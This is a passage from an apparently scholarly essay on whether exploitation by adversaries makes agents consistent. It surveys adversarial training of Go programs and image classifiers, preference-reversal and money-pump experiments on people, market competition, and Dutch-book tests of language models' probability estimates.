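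In 9x9 Go, Go-Exploit won 75% to 80% of its games against standard AlphaZero early in training and about 65% at the end. It also predicted the results of its own games more accurately. In Connect Four, it won about 60% at the end. Trudeau and Bowling tested it against AlphaZero and a fixed search program, so these results show that it learned faster, but not that it was harder for an exploiter to beat.

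Training from well-chosen starting positions has fixed a weakness in a Go program before. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening, until their training included positions from it. According to *Vision transformer*, the transformer program had trained without those positions and lost to the professional Ryan Li after he played the flying dagger. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

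Rings are harder to cover because they can form in many ways. An archive like Go-Exploit's would also probably contain few dangerous rings, since it draws on the program's own games and searches.

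## Does robustness in image classifiers extend to new attacks?

It is hard to say exactly which attacks a defended Go program should survive, because nobody can list every form a ring of stones might take. Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because a digital picture is a grid of numbers, and researchers can let an attacker change each number by up to a fixed amount. They can train a classifier against the worst change within that limit, then test it on larger changes or changes of a different kind.

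This work bears on coherence because the attacker looks for inconsistent answers. An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label for a picture. Since 2013 researchers have known that changes too small for people to notice can make an accurate classifier pick a different label. Suppose it gives a photo a 90% probability of showing a horse, and gives a nearly identical copy 10%. The axioms of probability alone don't link these two answers. If we add the premise that both pictures show the same animal, the answers are incoherent in the same way as Leela's two ratings of a rotated chess position, and a trader could profit from the difference.

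### Training against the worst small change

The standard defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its objective is

min over θ: E[max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D and δ chosen from S

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos in ten classes such as horses and ships, the attacker can usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The pictures still come from the training distribution D, as in passive training, and the attacker controls only the small change δ.

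For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained their network as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and change every number at random within the limit.
2. For each number, calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it two points in that direction.
3. Pull back any number that is now more than eight points from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture has had seven moves.
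5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels, and go on to the next batch.

Steps 1 to 4 are the inner search. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) writes the outer update in step 5 as

new θ = θ − λ · (average over the batch of ∇ℓ(θ, x + δ*, y))

where δ* is the change that the search found, ∇ℓ is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, and λ sets the size of the adjustment.

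To check whether the inner search was missing the worst change, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. It stopped at many different altered pictures, but their losses were similar, which suggests that other attackers using the same kind of information would not do much better. When the network was trained against a weaker attacker that took a single large step, it learned to handle the narrow set of changes this produced and had no protection against the attacker that took several steps.

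The finished network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried.

### Pictures the network has not seen

A network can resist attacks on all of its training pictures and still be fooled by attacks on new ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that classified every CIFAR-10 training picture correctly under attack. It classified about 87% of new pictures correctly without an attack and 47% with one.

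They suspected that the dataset was too small, and proved that in a simple case robustness does need more data. In this case, each class is a cloud of points around its own centre in d-dimensional space. If the clouds overlap by a suitable amount, one example is enough for a learner to tell them apart with at most 1% error. To resist changes of a fixed size, the learner needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, whatever learning method it uses.

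The extra data isn't always necessary. In pictures of handwritten digits, most pixels are almost black or white, so rounding each pixel to one or the other erases most small changes. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding this step to a network made it nearly as robust to moderate attacks as the best published defences, with no other change to its design or training. This is a general repair in the sense used earlier, but it relied on a person's knowledge of the pictures.

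Longer adversarial training can also make a classifier less robust to attacks on new pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a network's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test pictures throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% partway through and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos, accuracy under attack fell from 37% to about 15%. They call this decline robust overfitting, and a similar decline is rare in ordinary image training. Stopping early was usually the best remedy they found. Stopping the 2017 method early matched nearly all the gains claimed for newer methods.

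### The current figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It lowers a classifier's score if another attack does better. The newest entries on its CIFAR lists date from 2024. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The ImageNet tests allow changes of only 4, and their figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

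| Pictures | Classifier | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, 2017 method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, 2024 (top entry) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture of two classifiers, 2024 | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training, 2023 (top entry) | 75.2% | 42.7% |
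| CIFAR-100 | Mixture of two classifiers, 2024 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training (Swin-L network) | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the top CIFAR-10 entry on 300 million computer-generated images, as described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching that level with current methods would take around 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time.

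People also scored no higher than about 90% on the attacked pictures. The attack had altered roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Treating every picture within 8 points of the original as having the same label is therefore slightly wrong, and a classifier that scored 100% would sometimes keep the original label when it should change its answer.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that the scores under attack are all upper bounds, because someone may yet find a stronger attack, as has often happened. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), when AutoAttack's creators ran it on 49 published defences, they measured lower accuracy than reported for all but one, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defence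 on RobustBench scored 18.5% against it, but 7.4% when researchers ran two standard attacks and restarted one of them 30 times.

### Larger changes

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same small network with five different limits and tested each version at all five. These are its scores on CIFAR-10:

| Limit in training | No attack | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
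|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Some protection extends to changes larger than those used in training. A network trained on changes of up to 1 still classifies half the images correctly at 4, where an ordinary network gets almost none right. By 8, it has lost most of its accuracy. The drop can be steeper, as in Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, whose accuracy fell sharply just past the limit used in training.

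### Fog, snow and other unseen attacks

Larger changes of the kind used in training are a fairly mild test. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested classifiers on six attacks not used in their training. One makes large changes to a few pixels. The others warp the picture, distort its compressed form, or cover it with fog, snow or a striped texture. In each case the attacker adjusts the details to cause as many errors as possible.

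The researchers trained classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes and scored each one on an attack relative to classifiers trained specifically against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as the best of those specifically trained classifiers across six attack sizes.

| Limit in training | Correct, no attack | Score against the trained attack | Average score against six unseen attacks |
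|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against one attack tripled the average score against the six others, so the classifiers learned more than a patch for the attack they met. Past a limit of about 8, though, they kept improving against the trained attack while getting worse against the rest. A developer who tested only with the familiar attack would have picked a classifier with less protection against everything else. (The defended Go programs also beat the old exploiters and lost to new ones, but there the researchers didn't see added training lower resistance in this way.)

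Limiting the sum of the squared changes instead raised the average unseen score higher, to 50.7. Training against both kinds of attack at once used twice the compute and raised it only to 50.9. Kang and colleagues also tried training without an attacker, on random blends of ordinary picture edits. This raised one network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy.

Other defences try to clean the picture before it reaches the classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 65% and 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against two kinds of attack that its defence was not designed for. These are good scores, but Rice and colleagues note that stronger attacks broke several earlier defences that also processed the picture first.

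Reznik and colleagues dropped the requirement that the attacker start from a real photo. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of them confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Exactly one of the two classifiers had to agree with the person on every picture, so the four were bound to average 50%, and the result mainly shows that none was much better than the others. Better evidence comes from their test of 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

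### Does robustness cost ordinary accuracy?

In both tables above, accuracy without an attack falls as the training limit rises. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The robust models trailed the best ordinary model by an average of 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack. Much of that gap arises because the best ordinary models use stronger designs. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points, and only two robust models were more accurate, each by about 0.4 points.

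Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* that developers can make a classifier robust without losing as much accuracy on ordinary pictures, by mixing the probabilities from a robust classifier with those from an ordinary one. The robust classifier tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Its prediction can therefore determine the result on many attacked pictures, while the ordinary classifier's prediction can do so on unattacked pictures that the robust one would get wrong. On CIFAR-100, the mixture was 85.2% accurate without an attack and 38.7% accurate under attack. A later mixture listed by RobustBench scores less than one percentage point below the top entry under attack and almost eight points above it without an attack.

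Hou and Liu use a single network that takes the size of the expected attack as an extra input. On CIFAR-10, it scored 93.9% with no attack and 45.2% at an attack limit of 8, beating the network trained only at 8 in both cases.

A single network trained for robustness in the usual way does lose accuracy on unattacked images, but nobody has shown that all of this loss is unavoidable. The top CIFAR-10 entry is more accurate than the 2017 network both with and without an attack. But Bunzel puts the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model at 99.5%, well above any of the mixtures.

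### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular picture, no change within the limit alters the label. Suppose a simple classifier looks at two pixels with values a and b, and labels the picture "horse" if 2a − 3b is above zero and "deer" otherwise. For a picture with a = 100 and b = 50, the result is 50. If an attacker can change each value by at most 8, the lowest possible result is 2 × 92 − 3 × 58 = 10, so the label is still "horse" and no attack within that limit can change it. With a limit of 12, the attacker can lower the result to −10, which changes the label to "deer", so the guarantee no longer holds.

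One method for neural networks computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take, then checks that the right label scores highest even in the worst case. These ranges are usually too wide because they combine worst cases that can't all happen together, so the method can fail to certify a picture that is safe. Rice and colleagues note that exact methods exist but don't always scale to large networks.

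RobustBench lists a certified CIFAR-10 network from 2020 that classifies 44.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. It is proven to classify 32.24% of the test pictures correctly under any change up to the limit of 8. The best known attacks leave 32.64% correct, so its true robustness lies between those two numbers. The top entry's 73.7% robust accuracy has no proven minimum. But the certificate covers only changes within its stated limit, so it doesn't guarantee correct answers under a change of 9 or in fog.

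### From pixels to bets and trades

A limit on pixel changes works because pictures that are close together should nearly always have the same label. Claims and trades have no comparable measure of distance. "It will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow" differ by one word, but coherence requires their probabilities to add up to 1, not to be equal. Two wordings of the same question should get the same answer, but may share hardly any words. A preference cycle involves three choices, none of which is wrong by itself, and the options can be as different as an apple, a holiday and an employment contract.

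A developer training against incoherence would have to define the attacker's options by logical relations, such as a claim and its negation, or every set of three options on a list. A Dutch book would then prove that the agent's probabilities are inconsistent without needing any labels, whereas an image attacker has to assume that the original label is still right. That assumption is false about a tenth of the time at the usual limit on pixel changes for CIFAR-10.

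The search for an exploit is likely to be harder for a bettor than for an image attacker. An image attacker can adjust each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. A bettor can adjust his stakes this way, but he has no gradient to follow from one claim to another. Certificates would be possible for a short, fixed list of claims, but like image certificates, they would cover only the cases they were made for.

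The fog and snow results are the best guide here to what such training might achieve. They give some reason to expect that training an agent against one type of inconsistency would make it somewhat more consistent on others, and that training too hard on that type could undo part of the gain. They can't show how much would carry over from, say, negations to preference cycles, so a developer would need to keep some types of inconsistency out of training and test the agent on those.

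## Do money pumps and markets make people consistent?

Economists have run this kind of test on people by taking money from volunteers whose answers conflicted, then asking them similar questions in a setting where nobody could profit from a conflict. Most of these experiments use preference reversal, in which people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Preference reversal conflicts with the axioms of expected utility, though some other inconsistencies, such as changing one's mind over time, don't necessarily do so.

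### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, used a typical pair of bets. The safer bet gives an 81% chance of winning £4, and the riskier bet gives a 19% chance of winning £18. On average, the safer bet pays £3.24 and the riskier bet pays £3.42.

Suppose Anna would rather play a safer bet than a long shot, but says the long shot is worth £5 to her and the safer bet £3. If she means what she says, she likes the long shot as much as £5 and the safer bet as much as £3. She also likes £5 more than £3, so by transitivity she should prefer the long shot, which contradicts her choice.

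The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found many people like Anna. In their 1971 paper, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, volunteers played for points that they later exchanged for cash. In 32% of cases they chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In only 5% did they make the opposite mistake, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) points out that carelessness could explain some mistakes of both kinds, so the evidence against the standard theory is the imbalance between them. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result in 1979, but their experiments reproduced it.

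Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for the odds, but don't adjust enough. This hardly matters for a bet that nearly always wins, because little adjustment is needed. The long shot needs a large adjustment from its £18 prize, so people price it too high.

*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) tested this explanation by adding a third option, a sum of money between the two stated prices, which for Anna might be £3.50. If she chooses the long shot over £3.50, £3.50 over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot, her choices form a cycle. This happened in only 10% of the 620 reversals that allowed the test. In 66%, people priced the long shot above the sum of money but chose the money over the long shot. In another 18%, they did this and also underpriced the safer bet. Loomes and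 Pogrebna (2017) likewise found that cycles are not the main cause of reversals.

So most people who reverse make choices that are consistent with each other, but they set prices that conflict with those choices. They can remove the conflict by changing their prices, without changing which bet they would rather play.

### Turning a reversal into a loss

A trader can exploit Anna. He sells her the long shot for £5, lets her swap it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buys the safer bet back for £3. She ends up £2 poorer and has no bet.

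Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien tried this in 1985. Their volunteers chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve. The experimenters had told one group that they could make any trade consistent with its answers, but had not explained how they would use this power. They then took each member of that group through the three steps once for every reversal. Both groups answered all the questions again. Braga gives the results:

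| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average difference in price, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Exploitation cut reversals by about a third, compared with a ninth for the group that only practiced. But people who had just lost money through exploitation still reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

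Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) used a harsher method. They showed 83 people one pair of bets at a time and asked for a choice and a "fair" price for each bet. Anyone who reversed went through the losing trades at once, then answered again about the same pair, and so on until the answers agreed. Those who reversed on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds. Then everyone moved on to a new pair. Braga's account of the experiment gives enough detail to separate the people who had already lost money from those who had not:

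| Number who reversed | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 29 of 83 | 16 of 83 | 7 of 83 |
| People exploited on an earlier pair | none yet | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |
| People never exploited | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |

By the third pair, almost nobody who had lost money reversed again. People who had never lost money also reversed less often, though partly because those most likely to reverse had already lost money and were counted in the other group. The lesson clearly carried over to new bets.

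Chu and Chu's volunteers may still have learned only a narrow lesson. They never played any of the bets, so their earnings depended on the order of their prices and not on which bets they liked. Someone who named the same price for every bet could not have lost money, because the trader would have sold her the long shot and bought back the safer bet for the same amount. Braga therefore doubts that the experiment reveals much about markets, where people usually keep what they buy.

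### When nobody exploits the answers

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) asked whether people stay consistent when inconsistency costs them nothing. This is the closest human counterpart to training a language model against a bettor and then questioning it where nobody bets. Volunteers faced one set of bets in a market-like setting, where the experimenters traded against their reversals as Chu and Chu had. They also answered questions in a second setting without such trades, where some of the bets were hypothetical and offered prizes such as the chance to see a grizzly bear.

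People who learned consistency in the first setting also became more consistent in the second, even when the questions were about hypothetical bears. Cherry and colleagues call this a rationality spillover. It is better evidence than Chu and Chu's result that people became more consistent in general, because people who had only learned to avoid the experimenters' trades would have had no reason to change their answers in a setting without trades.

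However, people became consistent by lowering the prices at which they would buy or sell long shots, and they kept choosing the same bets as before. Anna would still pick the safer bet, but she might now say the long shot is worth £2.50.

Lower prices for long shots could be the right correction if people reverse mainly because they overprice them, since their prices would then agree with their choices. But the lower prices could also be simple caution. The trader profits by making Anna buy the long shot at her own price, so a high price is dangerous. A low price is safe as long as it stays below her price for the safer bet, whether or not it reflects what the long shot is worth to her. An agent that learned only this caution would change its prices without making its preferences any less muddled.

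One way to tell these apart is to offer Anna a choice between £3 and the long shot. If she takes the £3, her new price fits her choices. If she takes the long shot, she is inconsistent in a new way, and a second trader could buy the bet from her for £2.50 and sell it back for £3.

Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, found that exploitation also lowered the prices people later named for long shots presented without a safer bet, so the change extended beyond the kind of question that had cost them money. This doesn't settle why they changed, since people would name lower prices whether they had corrected a habit of overpricing or become wary of long shots.

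The same work included a version in which people only heard about money pumps through made-up examples and lost nothing, yet they still became more consistent. So people may not need to lose money if they understand how the loss would happen, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that an advanced agent could see the pattern behind its losses. But the volunteers may instead have guessed which answers the experimenters hoped for and given those, which would have cost them nothing because no money was at stake in either the lesson or the hypothetical questions.

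### Markets without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues doubt that this happens much outside the laboratory. Hardly anyone except confidence tricksters openly runs a money pump, and people mostly protect themselves with rules of thumb, such as ignoring strangers who come to the door with an offer. That rule protects them from one kind of exploitation without changing their preferences.

An ordinary market might still teach consistency in another way, by making mistakes expensive. To find out, Loomes and colleagues recruited 175 students and put them in groups of five or seven. They ran separate auctions for buying and selling each bet:

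1. In a selling auction, everyone starts with the bet and answers questions about the lowest price she would accept. In a buying auction, everyone starts with £9 and answers questions about the highest price she would pay.
2. The middle answer in the group sets the market price, and everyone willing to trade at that price does so.
3. The computer announces the price, and the group repeats the auction until it has done so six times.

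After all the auctions, each student chose between the two bets. One randomly selected decision then counted for real money, so the students had a reason to take every answer seriously. Their reversals were as follows:

| | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, first round | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, sixth round | 42 | 19 |
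| Buying, first round | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, sixth round | 41 | 12 |

The total rose slightly, from 59 to 61 for selling prices and from 49 to 53 for buying prices. The imbalance between the two kinds of reversal shrank a little in the selling auctions but remained large.

Market experience did reduce a different inconsistency. People usually demand more to give up something than they would pay to get it, and for the long shot the average gap fell from £1.46 to 53p. Loomes and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that part of the gap comes from haggling. A student who would be happy with £4 asks for £6, which helps in a street market but not in this auction. If the price comes out at £5, she misses a sale she wanted, and next time she asks for less.

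Nothing similar corrects a reversal. The auction compares Anna's price for the long shot with other people's prices for it, but never compares her two prices with each other or with her choice. She can therefore contradict herself in every round and see no sign that anything is wrong. Not even the first of the five conditions for exploitation to change an agent is met, because nobody in the auction is looking for her inconsistency.

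If people learn from expensive mistakes, the students whose prices were close to the market price should have learned the most, because a small error there decides whether they trade. In the sixth round, 58 students had selling prices close to the market price for both bets. Of these, 17 chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, while 5 did the opposite. These 58 students did no better than the rest of the group.

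### Values that follow the last price

An earlier market experiment, reported in Cox and Grether's *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), came out differently. Groups of five people sold each bet in five successive auctions. In each auction, the person who asked for the least sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price, and the other four played it. Braga reports results for 60 choices. Among the 36 in favour of the safer bet, the number that conflicted with people's prices fell from 27 in the first auction to 10 in the fifth. Among the 24 in favour of the long shot, it rose from 2 to 8. Reversals became less common overall and no longer went mostly in one direction, so random slips could explain many of those that remained.

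The rules of the auction may have produced this apparent gain in consistency. With five sellers, the second-lowest price is usually below what the typical seller wants. Cox and Grether found that people's prices tended to follow the last market price. If everyone's prices drift towards that low price, they fall furthest for long shots, where people's first answers are most spread out. Reversals then become rarer even if nobody has learned anything about their own preferences.

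In 2003, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found direct evidence of this drift, which they call shaping, in repeated auctions for lotteries. Anna can't learn from a stranger's price for a lottery ticket how much she would enjoy owning it, but if she is unsure what price to name, the last one is an easy place to start.

Whether a market seems to make people more consistent can depend on an arbitrary rule. Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler (2001) ran repeated auctions for coffee mugs among ten people. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, buyers gradually offered more and sellers gradually demanded less. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set it, buyers offered less and sellers demanded more. If the auctions had been revealing what the mugs were worth to people, the gap between bids and asking prices should have narrowed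 under both rules.

Loomes and colleagues removed this bias by using the middle price, and the reversals stayed, so shaping is a plausible explanation for much of what Cox and Grether saw. But Cox and Grether's volunteers also played most of their bets between auctions and watched the long shots lose, while the students in the later experiment didn't play any until the end. Braga suggests that losing a few times may have taught people what a long shot was worth to them. If so, they learned from the bets themselves and didn't need a market or an exploiter.

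Familiarity and real stakes may also be enough to make people consistent in some cases, even when nobody exploits them. The Swedish economist Peter Bohm offered 32 finance students a choice between 1,000 kronor after three months and 1,200 kronor after fifteen, and also asked them to bid for each claim in an auction. When the claims were real, only 15% of those who chose the earlier payment bid more for the later one. In groups that answered hypothetically, 62% to 81% did. However, the sample was small, and Grether and Plott's volunteers were inconsistent even with real money at stake.

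### Competition can protect an inconsistent consumer

Competition among exploiters may make it rare for people to meet a money pump. Someone who believes an apple will save his life might value it at $10 million, but a grocer with rivals across the street will sell it to him for the usual price. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) uses this example and then applies the idea to a consumer whose preferences change over time.

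She has money to spend over three days. On any day, she gives later days half the weight of the present one, so on day 1 she wants to maximize

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are what she spends each day and ln is the natural logarithm. On day 1 she gives days 2 and 3 equal weight. When day 2 arrives, she cares about it twice as much as about day 3, and she didn't see this coming.

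Suppose she starts with $300 for the first day, $200 for the second and $100 for the third. A trader with no competitors offers her a more even split of the last two days, which she likes just enough to accept. The next day he offers to undo it. The table, in rounded dollars, compares this with what happens when many traders compete for her business:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
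| Start | $300 | $200 | $100 | $600 |
| Single trader, after first trade | $291 | $146 | $146 | $583 |
| Single trader, after second trade | $291 | $184 | $92 | $567 |
| Competing traders, after first trade | $300 | $150 | $150 | $600 |
| Competing traders, after second trade | $300 | $200 | $100 | $600 |

The single trader makes $33 and leaves her with less to spend each day. When traders compete, they outbid one another until no profit is left. She still changes her mind just as much, but she ends up with what she had at the start.

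Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that, well beyond this example, no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, whatever she believes about her future behaviour. They assume that what she gets out of one day's spending doesn't depend on her spending on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives an alternative to this assumption that offers the same protection.

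More exploiters can therefore mean less pressure to be consistent. The consumer has a $33 reason to change if she faces a single trader, but no such reason if she faces many. The fourth condition, that an exploiter must profit, fails when too many traders try to exploit her.

An earlier version of the theorem, in Yariv and Laibson (2004), *Safety in Markets*, includes trading costs. Consumers can then lose money in this way, but only if they wrongly predict their own later behavior. A consumer who foresees her change of mind is safe even from the single trader in Laibson's example, although her preferences are just as inconsistent over time. The trader profits from a consumer's mistaken forecast as well as her change of mind, so by Gustafsson's standard this is not a clean money pump.

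Even when competition stops traders from profiting at her expense, she can still make herself worse off by trading. If she starts with $250, $200 and $150, trading at fair prices again takes her to $300, $200 and $100. On each of the three days, judged by what she wants on that day, she would have been better off with the original amounts. However, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) show that the loss from this kind of impatience shrinks towards zero as the contract gets longer.

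Hidden charges are harder for competition to remove. Suppose it costs a bank $100 a year to run an account, and half the customers run up $60 a year in fees they never expected. Competition brings the advertised price down to $70. The unwary customers pay $130, while the others pay $70 and go to, say, $10 worth of trouble to avoid the fees. A rival bank could explain the fees and offer an honest account for $100. But a customer who understands the explanation does better to stay with his current bank and avoid the fees, for a total of $80. Laibson calls this the curse of education. The fees are not a money pump, because the customers who pay them lack information. But exploiters in real markets can have the same reason as these banks not to teach their customers, which is that they profit only while the customers keep making the mistake. A developer who trains an agent against an attacker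 wants the agent to learn to avoid the mistake.

### How much do exploiters take?

Professional traders search for inconsistencies, mainly between the prices of shares, bonds and currencies, but some persist even in those markets. Duan and Hanaki note growing evidence that assets with the same returns do not always trade at the same price, although traders could profit from the difference.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave an influential explanation in 1997. Most of these traders invest other people's money. Suppose two shares entitle their owners to identical payments, but one costs $100 and the other $110. A trader borrows the expensive share and sells it, buys the cheap one, and waits for the prices to meet. If the gap widens to $20 first, he is $10 down on each pair. The opportunity is now better, but his clients see only the loss and ask for their money back, so he has to close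 the position at a loss. Knowing this could happen, he bets less in the first place. An exploiter who has correctly identified an inconsistency may therefore lack the money to exploit it.

Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum (2011) worked out a way to use shopping records to measure how much money a trader could make from ordinary shoppers' inconsistent choices. Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1 in one week, and the prices swap in the next. A shopper buys two packets of coffee and one of tea in the first week, and one of coffee and two of tea in the second, spending $5 each time. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $4, so she apparently prefers each basket to the other. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket in the week when it costs $4 and sell it to her in the week when she pays $5, making $2 for every $10 she spends.

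Echenique, Lee and Shum applied this measure to households' food purchases. They found many violations of consistency, but most were so small that the shoppers might have been consistent and the violations due to errors in the data. The measure also assumes a trader who knows the shopper's habits in advance and can step in between her and the shop. Since the trader would gain little and need to learn a lot about each shopper, it is unsurprising that nobody makes a living this way.

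### Learning and leaving

Exploitation can also make a population more consistent by bankrupting its inconsistent members, even if nobody learns anything. This can remove many inconsistent traders fairly quickly but have almost no effect on inconsistent shoppers, whose wages replace what they lose. The consumer who traded with the monopolist lost about 5.5% of what she had. If she earns a wage, she can lose that much every month indefinitely and stay in the market. A professional who trades with his own capital and loses 5.5% of it each time would have less than half left after 13 rounds.

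Evidence from real markets often can't separate the two processes. Loomes and colleagues cite a study by the economist John List of people who trade sports cards. The gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. They may have learned from trading, or people with large gaps may have done badly and quit. Even professionals weren't consistent in every way. In another of List's studies, card dealers still valued a set of cards less when it had more cards added to it.

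List and Daniel Millimet tested consistency of choice more directly in a field experiment with more than 800 people, and found evidence that market experience makes individuals' preferences more consistent. They then set up markets at a shopping mall, with buyers and sellers aged 6 to 18. Even when every buyer in a market had made inconsistent choices, prices and sales quickly settled close to what standard theory predicts for rational traders.

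The student auctions showed a milder version of the same result. By the sixth round, the gap between the market buying and selling prices for the long shot had fallen to 20p, too little to distinguish from zero, but individual students still asked for an average of 53p more than they would pay. A market price depends on the few people whose answers fall in the middle, so it can look consistent even when many inconsistent traders have neither learned to be consistent nor left the market.

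## How coherent are language models trained without an opponent?

A language model learns by predicting text from millions of authors, so it combines the views of many people, much as a market does. But nobody trades against its contradictions during training. If exploiters exert a pressure that this kind of training lacks, language models should still contradict themselves in ways that a bettor or trader could find. The probabilities they give do contradict each other in this way. Their preferences look more consistent, though part of that consistency depends on how researchers ask.

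### Searching for the best Dutch book

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company, and asked how likely various returns were the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges allow 14 events, such as "a small rise" or "a fall of any size", not counting the impossible event and the certain one. Each model answered each question in a separate conversation, so it could not see its other answers. The questions covered two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025, or 100 "stock-days".

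They then worked out how much a bettor could guarantee himself by trading at the model's 14 probabilities:

profit = max over b: min over j: Σ b(i) · (M(i, j) − p(i)), with Σ |b(i)| ≤ 1

Here p(i) is the model's probability for event i, and b(i) is the number of $1 tickets the bettor buys on it, which is negative if he sells. M(i, j) is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum gives the bettor's profit in his worst outcome, and the maximum chooses the bets that make this profit as large as possible. Without the limit on the total stake, he could double his profit by doubling every bet. A computer can solve this exactly by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under constraints of this kind.

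In one especially incoherent case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise, which add up to 0.7833, but assigned 0.8167 to either one happening. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for a total of 26.11 cents and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event for 27.22 cents. Whatever the stock does, the tickets he bought pay what he owes on the one he sold, so he keeps 1.11 cents for each dollar staked.

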